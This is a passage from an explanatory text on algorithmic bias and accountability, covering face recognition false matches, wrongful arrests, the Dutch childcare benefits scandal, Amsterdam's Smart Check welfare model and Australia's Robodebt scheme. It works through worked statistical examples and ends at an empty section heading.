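Suppose each vector had only two numbers. A suspect's photograph gives (0.6, 0.8), and two database photographs give (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The suspect's photograph scores 0.96 against the first and 0.60 against the second. If the threshold for a match is 0.9, the software reports only the first. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Each developer uses its own scale for scores, and a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96 per cent chance that the two photographs show the same person.

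Police searches have traditionally used no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, for a person to examine. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 faces belong to innocent people.

### One photograph against a million

Let f be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that wrongly produce a match, and N the number of people in the database. If the comparisons are independent and the culprit is not in the database, then

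expected false matches = N × f

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^N

In the one-to-one tests in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each algorithm's threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The table shows what this rate and two lower ones would mean for a search of a million people.

| False match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
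| 0.00003 | 30 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 10% |

At the highest rate, even a search that finds the culprit would also return about 30 innocent people. The culprit will often have the top score, but an officer cannot know whether the culprit is in the database.

Thirty false matches is too high an estimate for a typical mixed database, because NIST measures the false match rate on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Grother and colleagues cite a study in which such pairs produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs. On that ratio, a search of a million varied people would produce about 0.3 false matches. The formula also fails for algorithms that do not compare the photograph with each entry separately.

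Small differences between groups' false match rates matter a great deal in a large search. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the chance of a false match is 10 per cent, but for a group with ten times that rate it is 63 per cent. The make-up of the database matters too. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the women's false match rate is 100 times the men's. About 20 per cent of searches for women who are not in the database return a false match, compared with 0.8 per cent for men. Police databases often contain people with previous arrests, so heavier policing of a group adds more of its members' faces to the database, which raises the chance of a false match for others in the group.

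### Why some faces end up close together

In training, the developer adjusts the network until photographs of the same person get similar vectors and photographs of different people get different ones. As with the bank's loan model, the aim is a low average loss. If only 1 per cent of the people in the training data are West African women, mistakes about them barely affect the average, and the network can do well without learning the details that distinguish them from one another. Their vectors then lie close together, so two strangers from this group get a higher score than two strangers from a well-represented one. Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone, so more pairs of strangers from the under-represented group pass it.

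NIST names under-representation in training data as one possible cause of unequal false-match rates, and says developers have not generally trained their algorithms to equalise these rates. The gap appears even in high-quality portraits, so better cameras would not solve the problem. Poor photography mainly causes missed matches, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin.

### Gender Shades and the 2019 NIST study

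Unrepresentative test data can hide such a problem. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 pictures of politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Two did best on lighter-skinned men and the third on darker-skinned men. The error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7 per cent, as *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) notes.

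The face datasets in use at the time consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people, according to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021). If darker-skinned women make up 5 per cent of a test set, a 34.7 per cent error rate among them adds less than two percentage points to the overall rate.

Skin colour itself may not cause the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested several possible causes. Most of the darker-skinned women whom such software misclassified had short hair, but the experiments found that neither hair length nor skin type was responsible. They pointed instead to differences in the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks. Gender Shades tested gender classification, not face recognition. Gender classification assigns a single photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, whereas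 recognition compares two photographs. Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited the results as evidence about recognition anyway.

"Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects" tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from US government records of visa applicants, travellers and people under arrest. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the best-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common for women as for men. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

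Those results come mostly from comparisons of one photograph with another. NIST also found higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of a database of 1.6 million US police photographs. Some search algorithms, including one from the company Idemia, had no detectable gap, and those that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate. A developer therefore does not have to give up accuracy to treat groups more equally.

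### Where the developer works

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This is strong evidence against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder for a computer to tell apart. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces are in its training data, a connection other researchers noted in 2011.

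NIST did not examine the training data, so it could not establish the cause. Developers in China may also test more on local faces and notice errors among them sooner. Still, the pattern is consistent with the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which data explained more of the bias than the programmers' characteristics did. The pattern does not mean that Chinese software is fairer in general. An algorithm that distinguishes East Asian faces well may still confuse African ones, so a police force needs test results for the people it will search.

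### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best algorithms are now extremely accurate under good conditions. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, puts the success rate of searches by recent leading algorithms at 100 per cent when the person is in the database and the photographs are unaltered, reasonably clear and not too far apart in age. In one demonstration, algorithms found Grother's 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, even when searching with a later picture taken in full profile. But very low-resolution images can still produce false matches, which matters when police have only grainy security video.

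Differences between groups also remain. In NIST's 2025 examples, one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. The test database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that in NIST's latest tests its software came first in searches of 12 million police photographs and ranked in the top tier for how even its false positive rates were across groups.

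Police do not always use the latest software. In December 2025 the UK government published a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, of the algorithm that searches the Police National Database. Police search the database's 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The developer, Cognitec, had released the tested version in 2020 and had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

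At the setting police used, the algorithm found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person was in the database. The NPL also tested a lower threshold, and Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the false positive rates for it. At those rates, if 10,000 searches were run in each group for people who are not in the database, there would be false matches in 4 searches for white people, 400 for Asian people, 550 for Black people and 990 for Black women.

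Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* found that senior officers had known about the bias for more than a year, and that police forces had argued successfully against a measure to reduce it. The National Police Chiefs' Council had raised the threshold, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about losing leads, according to Briefly's copy of the story.

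The complaint had some basis, because a higher threshold also removes correct matches. But nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct, and the people most at risk of a false match had no say in the decision. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, objected that nobody had told it about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

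### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a security camera recorded a theft at a Shinola watch shop. Detroit police relied on a face recognition search that wrongly flagged the driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man, as a likely match. The video was grainy, according to WFIN's *Man gets $300K settlement after wrongful accusation; cops change facial recognition technology*, so whoever ran the search could have judged it unsuitable.

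The case then went to a photo line-up. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared the line-up with the video, or with a memory of the thief, would tend to choose him for the same reason. The line-up was therefore not a separate check. The detective could have prevented the arrest by first seeking evidence that did not depend on Williams's face, such as where he was at the time of the theft. The detective's superiors could have required this.

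Police arrested Williams in 2020 on his lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters. At first he wanted only an apology and a change in policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). He later sued. White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024) reported that the city agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000. Neither the detective nor the software's vendor paid any of the money.

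Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition match or because of a line-up based on one, and they must audit cases from 2017 to 2023, according to The Hub News' *Detroit agrees to pay 300k to man incorrectly arrested*. The restriction on line-ups is important because the line-up in Williams's case would have satisfied a rule that only required some evidence beyond the match. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* calls the new rules the strictest of any US police department, though the ACLU helped bring the suit.

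### Six months in jail

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she babysat four young children. She spent six months in jail because of a false facial recognition match by police in Fargo, North Dakota, and in September 2026 she sued the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

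*False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges police treated the match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without any supporting evidence. If so, the detective could have stopped the error before the arrest by checking where the woman had been. Any prosecutor or judge who reviewed the case had six months to ask what connected her to the crime apart from her face. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), and the court has not yet ruled.

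### Is a match treated as only a lead?

Police forces generally reply that a match is not evidence. The UK Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine every possible match and look for other evidence before they act on it. The calculation for a million photographs supports treating matches this way. If officers always made these checks, a false match would usually just take up some of their time and bring an innocent person some unwelcome attention. Even then, groups with higher false positive rates would receive more of that attention.

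Examining the photographs again is a weak check. Grother concludes that people are far worse than algorithms at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or short of time. The software also selects candidates because they look like the suspect, and the research on hiring suggests that reviewers tend to defer to software. An alibi or a fingerprint is much more useful because it does not depend on resemblance.

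A written rule does not guarantee that officers will look for evidence beyond a face recognition match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, although the department's policy already allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, according to the complaint. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

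The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. Both numbers are small for a widely used technology, which is consistent with the police claim that officers usually check their leads. But the known cases show that police sometimes arrest people on little more than a match. The true number of such arrests is unknown, because a case is counted only if someone discovers that the software was involved.

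### Who pays for a false match

On November 6, 2026, a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. Meredith held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage of the case, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which often protects US officials from having to pay damages. An officer who arrests someone because of a match alone may therefore be personally liable, though Osorio still has to prove that the arrest was based only on the match.

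Responsibility is harder to assign when the match comes from outside the police. According to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a private security system produced the match that led to an arrest in Reno, Nevada, and the police department's liability in the resulting lawsuit depends on how it trained its officers. Either the private operator or the officers could have prevented the arrest, the operator by checking the match and the officers by not relying on it.

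Regulators can also act against an organisation that uses the software. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. False matches led its staff to confront innocent customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. They noted that false matches were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

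CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, says that a match is only a lead and that officers should confirm it with independent evidence before an arrest. This advice is sound, but it also lets vendors blame the officer who ignored it. The developer chose the training data and usually recommends the match threshold, so it can reduce false matches before any officer sees one. The suits by Williams, Lipps and Osorio concern what police did with a match, so a victory for the plaintiff gives the developer little direct reason to improve its software.

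## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority built the model it used, whereas the police in the face recognition cases used software built by a company. The model was meant to pick out doubtful claims for childcare benefit, and the authority's staff acted on the results. Over several years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money that many of them could not repay. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

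The benefit dates from 2005. The state covers part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from 33.3 per cent for high earners to as much as 96 per cent for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return money. Advance payment also makes fraud possible. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The case became public around the time the tax authority was building its model, and added to existing political pressure to crack down on fraud.

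### How the model selected claims

The fullest official account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Another official account is *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, a 2021 letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer) from Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits.

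The tax authority's benefits office used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, before paying out, it ran new claims and changes to existing ones through the model, which gave each a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it was incorrect. The average score was 0.05.

Employees trained the model on thousands of claims that staff had checked by hand and labelled correct or incorrect. The more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The label did not separate fraud from honest mistakes, so claims from a parent who misread the form and a gang that used false names were both labelled incorrect. The tax authority maintained that it was looking for errors, not fraud, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that the authority's policy documents from 2016 described this supervision as a way to spot abuse early.

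Employees and data specialists chose most of the indicators in 2013 and kept those that helped distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones. The several dozen indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. One recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Training then set the weight of each indicator.

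An employee told investigators that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to staff each month. But the benefits office said that, in principle, staff checked every claim that scored above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring of the rest. Van Huffelen added in her letter that the number of claims checked depended on how many staff were free.

Those staff did not know a claim's score or why the model had selected it, but they knew that every claim they received was under suspicion. Hiding the score has some merit, since participants in the hiring experiment followed recommendations they could see. But without the reasons, staff could not ask a parent about the specific doubt or notice that nationality had raised the score. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer.

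Selection could delay a new claimant's first payment by a month or more. According to Van Huffelen, parents who already received the benefit kept it but had to wait for any increase. Amnesty International, however, describes an immediate suspension of payments.

### Why officials included nationality

Van Huffelen gave two reasons for the nationality indicator. One was the Bulgarian fraud, and the other was that staff had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the application. The second is no better a reason for extra checks than for clearer forms and help in other languages, which the office later offered.

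A deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could have a discriminatory effect. The office kept the indicator for another five years.

Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreigners can claim only if they live in the country lawfully. However, the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and its nationality indicator only separated Dutch nationals, including those with a second nationality, from everyone else. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory because the office could have used less intrusive information and had no objective justification for the distinction.

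The head of the benefits office said that being non-Dutch was never enough on its own to produce a high score. That is true of any single indicator in such a model, and nationality could still decide a borderline case. The government also told Amnesty International that recording whether someone was Dutch did not count as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this because a rule that treats Dutch people differently from everyone else distinguishes by nationality.

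In October 2018 the office removed the indicator from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. An analysis of the 1,000 highest scores found a disproportionate number of non-Dutch parents, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. Officials explained the analysis to an advisory committee in late 2019. Van Huffelen attributed the result partly to the larger benefits that poorer families receive, but accepted that she could not rule out bias.

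### How checks can confirm a false suspicion

A model that learns from past checks also learns from the decisions about whom to check. Suppose two groups commit fraud equally often, but officials suspect group A and check four times as many of its claims as of group B's, choosing at random within each group.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
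| Claims checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 25 |
| Frauds found per claim made | 1% | 0.25% |
| Frauds found per claim checked | 5% | 5% |

The files now contain four times as many fraudsters from group A. If officials divide next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the frauds they found, group A will again get 2,000 and the result will be the same. The suspicion seems to be confirmed every year, although it was wrong from the start.

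Dividing the number of frauds found by the number of checks shows that the groups have the same fraud rate, so a model trained only on checked claims could avoid this mistake if staff chose claims the same way in both groups. But if they followed up tip-offs in group A and checked group B at random, they might find fraud in 10 per cent of the checked claims in group A and 5 per cent in group B. The model would then learn that group A was twice as risky.

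The Dutch model's first training examples were mostly claims that staff had checked by hand. The office later added claims that the model had selected, along with some chosen at random. Random checks are the right remedy because they find errors in each group at their true rate, but their effect depends on their share of the examples. As the model received more correct claims from non-Dutch parents, nationality counted for less, though it took more than five years to disappear from the childcare model.

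Some of the labels were also wrong. When parents did not send documents, or the office failed to record them properly, staff could cut a benefit the family was entitled to. A group that faced more checks would therefore end up with more false records of error.

### What the model did and what people did

The model influenced whose claims staff examined, but the recovery rules largely determined how much parents had to repay for a mistake. The tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit if a signature was missing, or if parents paid their own contribution late or only in part.

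Suppose a family's childcare costs €20,000 a year and the state pays 96 per cent of it, or €19,200. The family should pay the other €800 but can prove it paid only €700. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by €96, but the tax authority could demand all €19,200 back. It could reclaim only about €6,660 from a high-earning family with the same childcare bill and the same missing €100, because that family had received less.

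If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they presumed without checking that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Amnesty International found that the threshold served only to speed up decisions on thousands of requests. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak accusations.

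Officials discriminated without the model too. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A separate team investigated organised fraud, mostly at childcare providers, and searched by nationality in some cases. Tax authority staff also recorded suspicions of fraud on a blacklist known as FSV. The courts offered little protection. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, allowed the tax authority to reclaim the full benefit for minor failings until it changed its position in October 2019.

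The model probably selected only a minority of the affected families. If it selected 100 childcare claims a month for staff to check throughout its use, it would have selected about 7,900 in total, while 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by 2021. The comparison is rough, since the number of checks varied and some of those parents turned out not to qualify. Amnesty International, the model's best-known critic, also called it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. A biased selection would mostly have caused delays and paperwork if the rules had been milder. Under the actual rules, small mistakes would have ruined families even without the model, though perhaps different ones.

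### What families lost

Parents had to repay sums that could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their jobs or their homes, and many experienced stress, illness or divorce. Authorities also took children of affected parents into care. The government had promised to reassess all those children's files but had not begun by September 2026, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). One couple's two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family.

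Nobody knows exactly how many families the tax authority wronged. Journalists who later investigated Amsterdam's welfare model put the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. The compensation scheme has made counting harder. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that, according to the newspaper NRC, the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal warnings that senior officials and politicians had ignored. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. It will not ask for the money back.

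### Who answered for it

In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. Investigators could not reconstruct everything, because the office had not documented the model's training before March 2016 and an employee, citing privacy law, had deleted the results of searches by nationality.

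A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The entire cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won that election and led the next government. Prosecutors also decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) issued its decision on the use of nationality that November, and Nextens reported that the resulting fine was €2.75 million. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, considered the violations especially serious because people cannot choose whether to deal with the government. A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in 2022 for the blacklist. Both fines came out of public money, so the responsible officials paid nothing themselves.

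In February 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry into Dutch fraud policy blamed the government, parliament and the courts. That conclusion fits the evidence about recovery rules better than an explanation centred on the model would. But dividing blame among so many institutions may mean that no one person is held responsible for much of the harm.

There is no public sign that anyone who designed or approved the model was dismissed, fined or prosecuted because of it, although the choices behind it can be identified. Employees selected the indicators, and the office kept using nationality after a deputy ombudsman had warned about its effects. Data protection law held the finance minister, rather than the people who made these choices, responsible for the processing, so the regulator could fine the minister.

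### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. Officials have completed nearly all the individual assessments, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses.

Affected parents can apply for compensation through a government website and may get an offer within a month. They can also tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation. It completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

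The state may also owe more to affected parents' children. In a judgment published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one such parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) noted the ruling in their questions to the government, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*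 analyses the model and its results.

The city took many of the precautions that the tax authority had neglected. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender, age and postcode. Its designers chose a type of model that let staff read the reasons for its results. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city also commissioned outside reviews, tested for bias and gave journalists the code.

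The training data remained a weakness. They came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels left room for subjective judgement. More than half of the examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

The city also had to decide what to call fair. The first version of the model gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

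| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, and by the others it disadvantaged non-Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Even if the groups had been equal by that measure, with 14 per cent of each wrongly flagged, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 35 per cent chance of a wrong flag, against 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation.

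The first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although nationality was not one of its inputs. The city's caseworkers had a different bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The correction and the live pilot

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training example counted. In a made-up example, investigators found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. Each non-Western applicant with a problem counts as 50/60, or 0.83 of a person, and each one without a problem counts as 50/40, or 1.25. The weights are reversed for Western applicants. Both groups then have a weighted problem rate of 50 per cent, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of error.

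In tests on past applications, this removed most of the difference between the groups. The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

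The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, so its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed because the pilot was small. If the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but z would be only 1.7, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

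Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But further tests would have affected real applicants, and the team could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a bias.

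### Should the city have tried?

The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had opposed Smart Check from the start. Its objections led the city to drop age and other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. This argument has some force, because at that rate 1,600 applications would include 48 frauds, and a model that flagged 10 per cent of applicants would send 112 other people to investigators even if it caught every fraud. But the city also wanted to catch honest mistakes before they became debts.

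Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected in principle to judging people by data on past behaviour. He also warned that correcting the bias against migrants in general could leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Lighthouse Reports similarly found that the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. De Zwart suggested that the city instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

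Defenders of the attempt reply that caseworkers are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it was also a decision, because it returned applicants to a process that the city's own tests had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their argument supports testing caseworkers as thoroughly as the model, but not using a model that performed no better. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who helped develop Smart Check, now rules out using AI to assess applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

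## Australia's Robodebt and the harm of one error repeated

Robodebt, a scheme that billed Australian welfare recipients for supposed overpayments between 2015 and 2019, used a fixed rule written by officials, not a machine-learning model trained on labelled data. The case isolates the effect of scale because most of the false debts came from a single faulty calculation repeated hundreds of thousands of times. In the Dutch childcare case, by contrast, a biased model, harsh recovery rules and officials' own prejudices did damage together, and nobody can fully separate their effects.

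The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview of what went wrong. (All sums below are in Australian dollars.)

### Income averaging

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but tax records often show only what an employer paid them over a financial year. The scheme divided that total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

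In an invented example, Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. The benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
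| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to $5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring Mia's bill to $6,435. If Y is the year's pay, f the amount a person may earn freely, t the rate at which the benefit falls and k the number of fortnights on benefit, someone who earned nothing while claiming gets a false debt of

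k × t × (Y/26 − f)

up to the whole of the benefit. If Mia had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, averaging would have given the right answer. But people tend to claim when they earn least, so spreading their pay evenly usually adds income to the fortnights when they had little or none. The mistakes therefore pile up in one direction instead of cancelling out.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

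The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared tax records with people's declared income for years. It used to select about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. An officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Staff averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed the result was accurate.

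Robodebt removed most of this work. The department planned 866,857 checks on three past financial years, as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, or about a million a year, roughly fifty times the old number of reviews.

The extra checks were also less likely to find real debts. The Royal Commission pointed out that earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money owed, although officials assumed that a great deal remained in hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies.

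Robodebt required recipients to disprove an alleged debt, whereas previously an officer had to establish that it existed. Some had to do this for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

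Many people never saw the letter, because the department sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people got in touch. If someone didn't reply, the system averaged their income and issued a bill. It did the same to people who logged in and confirmed their annual earnings, without warning them how it would use the figure. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

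The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible in 2023, counted 433,000 victims (The New Daily, 2023). Some of them had received too much benefit, and the government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, so these figures measure neither the share of bills that were wrong nor the distress they caused. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reported that some recipients went without food and some took their own lives.

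### The warnings

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about averaging, and they advised that it might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received advice in a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

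By December 2016, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had explained the fault to the government in writing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and in April 2017 he reported that the system's debts were accurate based on the information available. From then on, ministers cited his report against critics.

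Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also cancelled individual debts, ruling that averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, treating one error as if it were many unrelated ones. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that the method was not permissible, but officials never had it finalised.

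The government changed the scheme only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, almost three years after the fault had become public, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

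### Independent and shared errors

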